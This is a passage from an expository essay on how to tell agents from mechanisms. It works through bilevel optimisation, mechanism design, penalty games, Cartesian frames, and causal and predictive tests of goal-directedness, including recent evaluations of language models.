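Suppose the leader picks x, and the follower then picks y to make f(x, y) as small as possible while keeping g(x, y) ≤ 0. If the functions are smooth, we can replace the instruction "the follower picks the best y" with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

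∂f/∂y + μ ∂g/∂y = 0

g ≤ 0, μ ≥ 0, μg = 0

The number μ, called a multiplier, measures how strongly the follower's constraint restricts what he would otherwise do. The last condition requires either μ or g to be zero, so a constraint that is not at its limit has no effect. The leader then chooses x, y and μ together, subject to these conditions and any constraints of her own. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the version for any number of constraints and notes that all the conditions are of the usual kind except those that require a product to be zero.

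For the second spring owner, f is minus his profit, and g is −q2, because he can't sell a negative amount. The first condition becomes

2q2 = 12 − q1 + μ

If the leader sells less than 12, the only solution has μ = 0 and q2 = (12 − q1)/2, as before. If she sells more than 12, the only solution has q2 = 0, so the follower stays out of the market. Someone could solve the leader's problem from these conditions alone, without knowing that they describe a follower who wants to make money.

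The replacement is exact if the follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition. Convexity roughly means that the problem has no false peaks or valleys, and Slater's condition roughly means that some choice meets all the follower's constraints with room to spare. *Globally Solving a Class of Bilevel Programs with Spatial Price Equilibrium Constraints* (2023) uses both assumptions for its own market model.

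Without convexity, the KKT conditions can hold at a choice that isn't the best. Suppose a follower wants to maximize y² and can pick any y from −1 to 2. His best choice is 2, but the conditions also hold at −1, where no small move improves his result, and at 0, his worst choice, where the slope is zero. A leader who wants him to pick 0 and uses the KKT conditions as her constraints would wrongly treat 0 as a choice he might make.

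### Ties, simultaneous moves and habits

The substitution also causes problems when the follower has several best replies. Suppose a seller names a price for a vase that a buyer values at 50. He will buy at any lower price, but at exactly 50 he doesn't care whether he buys. In the *optimistic* position, we assume that he then does what suits the seller, so she should charge 50. In the *pessimistic* position, we assume that he does what suits her least, so she earns nothing at 50. She then has no best price, because for any price below 50 there is a higher one, still below 50, that earns her more.

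The buyer's preferences don't determine which assumption is right. *Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2021) describes the pessimistic version as more realistic because it assumes no cooperation between leader and follower. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), that version effectively has three levels instead of two, since solving it also requires finding which of the follower's best replies is worst for the leader. The vase sale still involves only one seller and one buyer, so the number of levels doesn't tell us the number of agents either.

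A different difficulty arises if the spring owners decide at the same time. Each then makes the best reply to the amount they expect the other to sell, and the two replies are consistent only when both sell 4. The price is then 4 and each earns 16. If the first owner sold 6, as she would as leader, the second would still sell 4, because he wouldn't see her decision in time. The price would fall to 2 and she would earn only 12.

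We could still describe her as a monopolist, with a demand curve of 8 − q1. But this curve depends on his selling 4, which he does because he expects her to sell 4. So we have to find both choices together, whereas when she moved first we could work out her constraint from his problem and then solve hers.

Finally, the follower may not optimise. Suppose he sells 3 units every day out of habit. The price is then 9 − q1, and the leader does best by selling 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25. If she wrongly assumes that he makes the best reply, she will sell 6 and earn 18. She may never discover the mistake, because 3 happens to be the best reply to 6, so the outcome matches her prediction.

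We can easily correct her demand curve once we know his habit. If he replies to q1 with any fixed rule R(q1), she faces a price of 12 − q1 − R(q1). So a follower can become a constraint without being rational, as long as his replies are predictable. The leader also can't infer from a demand curve of 6 − q1/2 that her rival is rational, because a machine that always released half of 12 − q1 would have given her the same curve.

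### The taxation principle

In a market with a leader, only the leader faces a fixed opportunity set that includes the other's reactions. Some rules give everyone a set of this kind. Economists call a rule that turns people's reports into results a *mechanism*. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if nobody can do better by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report.

Suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins a painting but pays only the second-highest bid. If the other bids are 30 and 50, Ann can either get the painting for 50 or get nothing and pay nothing. Her bid determines which happens, but it can't change the price. If the painting is worth 70 to her, bidding 70 gets her the better result. She is in the same position as a shopper looking at a painting with a price tag of 50.

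If winners pay their own bids instead, the auction isn't strategy-proof. Ann could win by bidding 51, so a bid of 70 would cost her 19 more than necessary.

The general result is the *taxation principle*. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea back to at least Peter Hammond's work in 1979, and the name to Roger Guesnerie's in 1981. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) restate Hammond's theorem for rules that match applicants with institutions, such as schools or hospitals. An applicant's menu is the set of institutions she could get by changing her report while the other reports stay the same. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each applicant always gets her favourite institution from her menu.

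If a person can't gain by misreporting, nothing else on her menu can be better than what she gets by reporting truthfully. Conversely, if she always gets the best item on her menu, she can't gain by misreporting, because any report gets her something on that menu.

The menu is obvious when three housemates pick rooms in turn: the first has a menu of three rooms, the second has two and the third has one. It is much less obvious in *deferred acceptance*, a widely used matching method. In the usual version, applicants apply to their favourite institutions first, and each institution provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Gonczarowski and colleagues find the menu of an applicant, Ann, by running the method without her, with the institutions making the offers, and listing every institution that would rather have Ann than the applicant it gets.

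Suppose that, without Ann, a northern hospital would get Bob and a southern one would get Carol. If the northern hospital ranks Bob above Ann and the southern one ranks Ann above Carol, Ann's menu includes the southern hospital but not the northern one. The hospitals' priorities and the other applicants' wishes affect Ann only through this menu. Gonczarowski and colleagues recommend describing mechanisms this way because people often misreport their preferences even when they have nothing to gain, perhaps because they don't realise a mechanism is strategy-proof.

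One can also measure how little information a menu carries about the other participants. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) defines a mechanism's *taxation complexity* as the number of bits needed to specify which menu a participant faces. If bids in Ann's auction are whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64 possible prices and so 64 possible menus, and specifying hers takes 6 bits however many rivals she has. A seller who set a minimum price of 50, with no other bidders, would give her the same menu as a rival who bid 50.

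But we can't turn everyone into a fixed menu at once. Ann's price is 50 because someone else bid 50, and that person's price is 70 because Ann bid 70. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states more generally that, with finitely many participants, each person's menu depends on the messages the others send. In a very large economy, one person has a negligible effect on the rest, so everyone can face something like a published tax schedule. Even then, the schedule has no effect unless someone chooses from it. The taxation principle lets us replace the other agents each participant faces with a menu, but it never replaces the participant who chooses.

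### A player who sets a penalty

We can also start with one decision maker and a constraint, and replace the constraint with a second player. Suppose someone wants to make x² as small as possible, but x must be at least 1. The answer is x = 1.

*Games and Duality*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, explains how to turn problems of this kind into a game. Player 1 may now pick any x, including values below 1. Player 2 picks a penalty y, which can't be negative, and Player 1 pays her

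L(x, y) = x² + y(1 − x)

If x is 0.4, Player 1 incurs the penalty on a shortfall of 0.6. If x is 1.5, he gets a rebate on the extra 0.5. Player 1 wants L to be small and Player 2 wants it to be large.

Suppose Player 1 prepares for the worst. If he picks an x below 1, there is no limit to how much he could lose, because Player 2 can set the penalty as high as she likes. If he picks 1 or more, he can lose at most x², because a penalty above zero never gains her anything. So his safest choice is x = 1, which solves the original problem.

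Player 2 can prepare for the worst too. At a penalty of y, the cheapest x for Player 1 is y/2, and he then pays y − y²/4. This is largest when y = 2, and its value is 1. The pair x = 1 and y = 2 is therefore an equilibrium. With a penalty of 2, Player 1 pays

x² + 2(1 − x) = (x − 1)² + 1

which is smallest at x = 1. When x is 1, Player 2 gets 1 whatever penalty she sets, so she can't gain by changing it either.

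In Elster's terms, the game moves a requirement from the first filter to the second, where it works like a parking fine.

### Why the penalty player isn't a second agent

If the requirement that x be at least 1 comes from something like the strength of a beam, nobody is setting a penalty. We can still get the multiplier, 2, from the original problem without mentioning a player. It is the rate at which the lowest possible cost rises as the requirement increases. If the requirement rises from 1 to 1.1, that cost rises from 1 to 1.21, or about 2 per unit.

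Player 2 also changes when we rewrite the constraint. If we write it as 2x ≥ 2, her penalty falls from 2 to 1. If we write it down twice, there are two penalties, and any pair that adds up to 2 will do. This is the same redundancy that upset the count of degrees of freedom. And if we include the requirement in Player 1's list of permitted choices, so that he can't pick anything below 1, Player 2 disappears, which wouldn't happen to a real person just because we had written the constraint in a different place.

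The equivalence breaks down if x can only be 0 or 2. Player 1 must then pick 2 to meet the requirement, at a cost of 4. But the most Player 2 can guarantee herself is 2, and the game has no equilibrium of the kind we found before. If she expects him to pick 2, she will set the penalty to zero to avoid paying a rebate, and he will then prefer 0. If she expects him to pick 0, she will raise the penalty, and he will switch back to 2. *Games and Duality* warns that penalty methods can fail in this way when a problem isn't convex.

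A penalty can still come from an agent. A regulator might charge a firm 2 for each unit below its target and pay it 2 for each unit above. The firm would then have exactly Player 1's problem, with someone on the other side. *Games and Duality* interprets Player 2 as a market that sets the prices of resources. A market price usually depends on the decisions of many people, but that doesn't mean the market itself decides anything.

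Prices can also change how many deciders we need on Player 1's side. Suppose two pumps must deliver at least 4 units of water between them. Delivering x units from the first costs x², and delivering z units from the second costs 3z². A manager who runs both pumps and minimises the total cost will take 3 units from the first and 1 from the second, at a cost of 12. Now suppose the pumps belong to two people who never speak to each other, and each is paid 6 per unit. The first owner will deliver 3 units, which maximises 6x − x², and the second will deliver 1, which maximises 6z − 3z². With the price in place of the constraint, the two owners deliver the same amounts as the manager.

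### Cartesian frames

In a *Cartesian frame*, we can swap the agent and its environment without rewriting either. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of things an agent could do, a set E of states its environment could be in, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair of an option from A and a state from E. If both sets are finite, the frame is a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns.

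In their example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road has a good view in the sun but is slow in the rain, while the highway is always fast. The numbers stand for how much she likes each result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If we transpose the table, it has three rows for the weather and two columns for the roads. Read in the usual way, it now describes weather that can choose to be rainy, cloudy or sunny, in an environment where the driver may be on either road. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the *dual* of the original frame. It contains the same six entries and is just as good a frame, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the agent is the driver or the weather.

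Transposing a frame can turn the least powerful agent into the most powerful. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines an agent as *controlling* a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another rules it out. Suppose a bystander has only one option, in a world where it may or may not rain and someone else may or may not carry an umbrella. The bystander's table has one row and four columns, so the bystander controls nothing. The transposed table has four rows and one column, and describes something that controls both the umbrella and the rain.

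Frames can also describe Ann and Bob's corridor in several ways. Ann's sides can be the rows and Bob's the columns, or the other way round. We can also treat the pair as one agent with four rows, one for each combination of sides, and an environment with a single column. One aim of the theory is to compare such descriptions, for example by defining when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. Under the theory, all three descriptions of the corridor are allowed and none is uniquely correct.

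Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can choose freely among its options, and study what follows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why one might not want to take the boundary between agent and environment for granted. It contrasts someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through a controller, with someone acting in a world that contains her. The boundary between player and game is clear, but the second person is made of the same sort of parts as her surroundings. A Cartesian frame still draws a boundary, as one useful way among others of dividing up the world.

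### Can something else break the symmetry?

In practice, nobody misreads the driver's table, because its rows are labeled with the names of roads and we already know that drivers choose roads and that nothing chooses the weather. But we learned this from drivers and weather, not from the table. If the rows and columns stood for unfamiliar things, such as two chemicals in a cell, the labels wouldn't help.

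A better reply is to add structure that only an agent would have, and the ability to respond to information is a natural candidate. Suppose a walker must decide whether to take her umbrella before she knows the weather. Her table has two rows, one for taking it and one for leaving it. If she can look out of the window first, it has four: always take it, never take it, take it only in the rain, and take it only in the dry. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says she can then *observe* the rain, because for any two of her options she also has one that copies the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't.

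The two sides now differ, because the walker can make her umbrella depend on the rain, but the rain can't depend on the umbrella. In general, an agent can't observe anything it controls. If the walker could both observe and control whether she takes the umbrella, she would have the option of taking it exactly when she doesn't take it, which is impossible. So we can sometimes tell from the pattern of entries which side responds to the other.

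However, a car's windscreen wipers might have a dial with four settings: always on, always off, on only in the rain, and on only in the dry. The wipers have the same table as the walker, so by this definition they observe the rain. The added structure shows that one side can respond to the other, but a thermostat also responds to a room.

We might instead break the symmetry by adding values. The numbers in the driver's table describe what she likes, and the weather has no such numbers. But whoever writes the table decides which side gets values. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that we can give the environment a utility function too, which turns the frame into an ordinary game, though the paper describes this as a bit weird. The penalty player is an environment of this kind, with a payoff equal to whatever Player 1 pays.

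To justify attributing values to the driver but not to the weather, we need evidence that her choice of road depends on what she stands to gain, and that the rain does not depend on any such gain. The leader at the spring needs similar evidence to tell whether a rival's choices help determine her demand curve. A rise in the rival's costs might shift the curve if they do, but not otherwise.

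## Can interventions tell an agent from a mechanism?

If an agent acts as it does because of the consequences of its actions, it should act differently when those consequences change, while a mechanism should carry on as before. So we can try to tell them apart by changing the consequences and checking whether the behavior changes too.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this idea. It contrasts a firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

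### Changing what the follower earns

In the market with two springs, the leader faces a price of 6 − q1/2 when she sells q1 units, and a monopolist with the right customers would face the same line. Now suppose the second owner has to pay 2 for every unit he sells. His profit becomes q2(10 − q1 − q2), which is highest when

q2 = (10 − q1)/2

The leader's price is then

12 − q1 − (10 − q1)/2 = 7 − q1/2

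Her line moves up by 1, as long as she sells less than 10 units, so that he still sells some. She now does best by selling 7 units at 3.50 instead of 6 at 3. If the line had come from a fixed demand curve, or from a machine that always releases half of 12 − q1, the charge would not have moved it.

The charge has to change what the follower gains without changing what he can do. If his costs rise because a pipe is clogged, a machine might also release less water. The change also has to affect which option is best. A licence fee of 2 a day would lower his profit by the same amount at every quantity, so he would go on selling as before unless it drove him out of business. And he has to know about the change. If he doesn't respond, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody is choosing, especially since someone who sells 3 units every day out of habit might not respond either.

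Responding to an intervention isn't conclusive evidence of agency, because a machine could read the unit cost c from a dial and release half of 12 − q1 − c. But the experiment can distinguish some cases that choice records can't. If we paid a person more for placing the ball higher on the slope, she would stop putting it at the lowest mark, whereas a ball left to roll would still end up there.

### Paying Bob to get in the way

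Suppose passing Ann in the corridor is worth 1 to Bob and a block is worth 0. One intervention is to secretly offer him 3 each time they end up blocked. Another is to push Ann to her other side at the last moment.

| Why they matched | After the offer to Bob | When someone pushes Ann |
|---|---|---|
| A rigid bar joins them | They still match | Bob swings with her |
| They made an agreement | Bob blocks her, if he is willing to break his word | Bob keeps to the agreed side |
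| Bob copies Ann | Bob watches her and does the opposite | Bob follows her |
| Both follow a coin | Bob does the opposite of what the coin indicates | Bob keeps to the coin's side |

The offer distinguishes the bar from the other three causes, and the push distinguishes copying from the agreement and the coin. We could tell the agreement from the coin by changing the clocks and seeing whether the pair switch sides. But if Bob copies Ann by reflex, the offer makes no difference, and his copying works much like the bar.

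If Ann learns of the offer and still wants to pass, she will try to match Bob while he tries not to match her. Unless one of them can see the other move first, the only equilibrium is for both to pick a side at random, and they will match about half the time.

Bob is still a person when a bar joins him to Ann, but he can't produce a block, so he can't act on an offer to pay for one. An offer of 3 for passing on the left might work better, because he could lean on the bar. The experimenter therefore has to know something about Bob's options before concluding much from his failure to respond.

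### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues make this idea precise by giving every ordinary variable, which they call an *object-level* variable, a partner called a *mechanism* variable. The mechanism variable determines how the object-level variable depends on the variables that affect it. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and sets off to the left or the right. The ground is icy, and one of the outer squares contains cheese.

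| Object-level variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| The direction in which the mouse sets off | The mouse's decision rule |
| The square where it ends up | How likely it is to slip the wrong way |
| Whether it gets the cheese | How likely the cheese is to be on the right |

On the ice, the mouse goes the way it intended 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should try to go left. It should also try to go left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. If both things change, it should try to go right again.

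The mouse can respond only if it has a chance to learn, so an intervention on a mechanism has to last through many trials. The experimenter measures the mouse's decision rule after its behaviour has settled. An intervention on an object-level variable, such as carrying the mouse to the left square in a single trial, comes too late to alter the rule.

Kenton and colleagues turn the results of such experiments into a list of agents in four steps:

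1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change the first. If the second changes at any setting of the others, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Do this for every pair.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut the first mechanism's object-level variable off from everything it affects. Keep the arrow as a candidate if the second mechanism still responds.
3. Now cut the second mechanism's object-level variable off from everything it affects. If the second mechanism still responds, drop the candidate. Arrows that survive are *terminal*.
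4. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision. Goals and decisions that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse's case, step 1 produces arrows to the decision rule from both other mechanisms. If the experimenter then hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese passes step 2 automatically, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. It also passes step 3, because the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese's location if the experimenter instead puts it in a random square whichever way it sets off. The model therefore contains one agent, which chooses a direction in order to get cheese. Cheese had to be on the list of variables, but nobody had to specify in advance that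 it was the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right agents under five assumptions. These include that agents always choose optimally and don't switch between equally good rules for no reason, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The assumptions are reasonable for small computer simulations, but nobody could run the full set of experiments on a parliament.

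### When two agents count as one

The method can separate agents inside one machine. Some learning programs have a *critic*, which predicts the reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. If actions start to lead to different rewards, the critic adjusts its predictions, and the actor changes only because the predictions do. Each part's rule has a terminal arrow from a different goal, so Kenton and colleagues count two agents.

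But the method fails when two agents have the same goal. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a human and a robot make separate decisions that affect a shared payoff, and the method assigns every decision to one agent. They call this result incorrect and suggest that a future version might use what each party remembers to tell the two apart.

This problem also arises with Ann and Bob. If one variable records whether the pair get through, and both want to, the method counts them as one agent, even if they are strangers. It can count two if each has a separate payoff, because the offer to Bob changes only Bob's payoff. So an intervention can show that Bob's choice depends on the outcome, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a team from two individuals who want the same thing.

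### Which variables are mechanisms?

Someone has to decide which variables are mechanisms before using the method. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define "mechanism". We can model the mouse with or without mechanism variables. The two models have essentially the same causal content, but the method finds an agent in only one of them.

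Kenton and colleagues give a partial answer in an appendix, for situations that repeat. Suppose a gambler plays two slot machines over and over, and her choice in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If the machines had paid out at different rates, the first round might have gone differently, and so might her second choice. When we leave the first round out of the description, the payout rates seem to affect her way of choosing directly. The method needs this kind of arrow between mechanisms, and here we derived it from ordinary choices and payouts.

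This works well for slot machines and for a mouse in repeated trials. It is less helpful for a decision someone makes only once, such as whether to emigrate. We also need to decide what counts as another round of the same situation, and which features stay constant between rounds.

### Agents and devices

An alternative is to ask which kind of explanation predicts behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. They compare two hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, while an *agent* usually takes the best action for some goal. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, then after we see a record of behaviour,

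P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to the record, averaged over possible goals, and D is the probability that the device hypothesis gave to it, averaged over possible rules.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons. The triangle is either a device or an agent. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes.

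Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes five more steps that way along an open corridor. The device hypothesis gives each of the four moves an equal chance at first, then updates after every step, so D is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56. If each step is the single best move towards one balloon, the probability of those steps under that goal is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. That balloon had a one-in-four chance of being the goal, so A is about 1/24, and P(agent) is about 0.7.

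If the triangle then meets a wall and turns towards the same balloon, P(agent) rises to about 0.89. Nothing observed so far shows how the device would behave at a wall, so the turn has a probability of only 1/4 under the device hypothesis, compared with 6/7 under the agent hypothesis. This is why a winding route to a goal favours the agent hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues report how well each hypothesis predicted several paths. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

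| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results are mostly sensible, but neither hypothesis explains random movement well. The device hypothesis gets a probability of 0.92 for random movement only because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

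The verdict can also depend on whether we allow the agent to change its goal. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, where lower is better. That was better than the 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, but worse than the 30.3 for an agent that could change its goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from planning remains. Orseau and colleagues avoid it here by assuming that agents usually choose well and that only four goals are possible. They face another difficulty when they consider all computable rules and goals, because a device's rule can itself contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed amount of extra code. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But if agents' planning is exempt from this penalty, everything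 may look like an agent, so agents then need a separate penalty.

Kenton and colleagues raise the different objection that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent because the rock's size happens to be ideal. They also point out that when a system makes only one choice between two actions, its behaviour is already so simple that no goal can make it simpler to describe.

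### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their measure asks how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They don't assume that it pursues the goal well. For a single decision, they predict an action d in a situation s with the probability

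π_β(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s))

where U is the expected value of the action for the proposed goal and the sum runs over all n available actions. The number β represents competence. When β is zero, the prediction is random, and as β grows, it concentrates on the best action. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

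The average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, the scores are added together before taking the maximum.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse can smell which side it is on, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two actions.

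A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero on MEG because it reaches the cheese only half the time. If we always put the cheese on the right, the same mouse scores 0.69. Like a record of choices, MEG then doesn't distinguish a mouse that follows the cheese from one that always goes right, so we have to move the cheese to find out which it is.

MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. But a negative score wouldn't separate the mouse's goal from its planning.

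In experiments by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated system moved around a grid of 4 by 10 squares and had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The researchers made its moves increasingly random and scored it both for the goal it was supposed to have and for the best-fitting goal that a neural network could find.

| Chance of a random move | Intended goal | Best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
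| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the moves become more random, as they should. But at 10%, the second score is more than ten times the first, so the score depends heavily on the choice of candidate goals.

In a second experiment, the goal grew from one square to as many as four, which made the task easier. The score of the best policy for the intended goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, because many other policies would also succeed. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained this well. With one square, this score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the intended goal, which is possible because the search for a better goal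 guarantees only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

The most serious limitation of MEG is that it depends on which variables a goal can refer to. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because we can say its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude the system's actions and consider its effects on other things. They acknowledge that Kenton and colleagues' interventions might help separate real goals from those that fit the system's behavior only in familiar conditions, but leave this for future work.

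### Tests since 2025

Some later work applies these ideas to language models. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might want it but have a poor sense of smell, or might smell perfectly well and not care much. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from willingness by first testing a model on parts of a task. A model that can take accurate measurements but takes too few when it needs a good estimate counts as less goal-directed than one that takes enough. This improves on judging by success alone, although a model may also fail because it can't combine abilities it has separately.

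*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for information inside the model. It changes the environment in controlled ways and includes tasks with several goals, to see whether behaviour that looks goal-directed persists. Both parts address weaknesses that MacDermott and colleagues identified in their own measure.

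*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and also finds problems with attempts to locate goals inside a model. The large gap between the two scores on the grid gives this view some support. But people who agree on the variables and the candidate goals should get the same score, so the measure isn't merely a matter of opinion.

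*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the causal approach to groups. One of its results is, roughly, that a group isn't an agent in any interesting sense if its parts have fixed mechanisms and our description of the group preserves all the differences in its inputs. For example, calling two ordinary thermostats a heating system doesn't make them an agent, as long as we keep track of both readings. This is a reason to check whether a group's members respond to incentives, but it doesn't imply that every group whose members do so is an agent.

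### Who wins in a conflict

Thalos distinguishes control from causation. On her provisional account, one thing *ranks over* another if its instructions or processes override the other's when the two conflict. The clearest example is an army, where a general's order overrides a captain's. Rank may be partial, with some pairs left unranked, or apply only to certain matters.

She gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail at the top of a hill, although he won't need them until he reaches the bottom. On the way down, everything happens as it would have if the brakes had worked. But he loses control when they fail, not when he presses the pedal and finds out. So control depends on what would happen in a conflict, even if no conflict occurs.

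Thalos uses this to criticise causal methods that vary one factor while holding the rest fixed. Suppose nitrogen helps a plant to grow only if the soil is wet, while water always helps. If we keep the soil dry, we will wrongly conclude that nitrogen has no effect. Kenton and colleagues would avoid this mistake, because they try every setting of the other variables. But Thalos still has a point about what such diagrams leave out. Their diagram would have one arrow from nitrogen to growth and another from water to growth, but it would not show that water determines whether nitrogen works.

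Interventions can still reveal rank. We could ask the driver to press the brake pedal at the top of the hill, just as we could give Ann and Bob conflicting instructions and see who gives way. Thalos warns that control is very hard to diagnose in practice, and ordinary behaviour may contain few conflicts to learn from.

Rank also differs from both freedom and agency. The lost toddler has all the freedom in Thalos's sense, but his parent outranks him once she finds him, because she can carry him home regardless of what he wants. A safety valve outranks the person operating a boiler, at least on pressure, but it isn't more of an agent than the operator is.

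### A thermostat, a lookup table and a frozen policy

These tests disagree about some simple systems, such as a lookup table and a frozen policy. Suppose the lookup table has two lines, which make a robot mouse go left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right. Suppose the frozen policy is a program that learned to play a game well but has stopped learning.

| | Thermostat | Lookup table | Frozen policy |
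|---|---|---|---|
| Causal criterion | Not an agent alone | Not an agent alone | Usually not an agent alone |
| Agents and devices | Roughly even | Probably an agent | An agent if it plays well |
| MEG | High | High | High in familiar conditions |
| Rank | Ranks over the heater | Ranks over the wheels | Depends on who can override it |

We can apply the causal criterion to the thermostat by rewiring the heater to cool the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the temperature is below 20. If it is 5 degrees outside and the heater runs at 2 kilowatts, the room will settle at −15. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms.

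Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the mechanical description, "switch on when it's cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near 20". MEG gives the thermostat a high score for controlling the temperature because it reliably makes the better of its two choices. Over short steps, the score would be the same if we rewired the heater so that the thermostat reliably made the worse choice. Because the score is unsigned, it clearly seems to miss the important difference between reliably making the better choice and reliably making the worse one.

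The lookup table scores as a probable agent on the comparison between agents and devices. Suppose the robot makes 100 correct moves, 50 in each direction, and cheese is the only goal we consider. The device model has to learn a separate response to each position of the cheese, so it gives the whole record a probability of 1/51². The agent model has only one possible goal, so it gives the record a probability of 1/101. P(agent) is then about 0.96. A real mouse with the same record would get the same result. The robot and the mouse would also score the same on MEG, at 0.69.

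If we reverse the robot's wheels, the table keeps sending it away from the cheese, so it fails the causal test. But we could make it pass by adding a sensor for reversed wheels and two more lines to the table. For any finite set of changes an experimenter plans to try, someone who knew the plan could write a table with the right response to each. A series of such experiments can therefore show at most that the system's behaviour depends on consequences over the range we tested. It can't show by itself that the system works out what to do.

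The tests give the most conflicting results for frozen policies, whose settings no longer change. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, that picks moves without searching ahead. It still plays well, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its settings. Kenton and colleagues say that such a policy generally isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed. They count the training process as an agent, because training under the new rules would have produced a different policy. However, some frozen policies can remember recent events, and might notice that their controls were reversed and compensate.

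If the training process counts as an agent, the bakery market as a whole oddly seems to pass the causal test, with staying in business as its goal, even though no baker ever adjusts her output. Recall that when bakers pick their outputs at random and close if they lose money, the survivors make about 100 cakes a day. If the daily cost of making q cakes changes from 500 + q²/20 to 125 + q²/5, with the price still at 10, and a new group of bakers opens, only those who make about 25 cakes will survive. If closures no longer depended on losses, the output of the bakers who remain would not respond to the change in costs.

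## Does being an agent depend on how the system is described?

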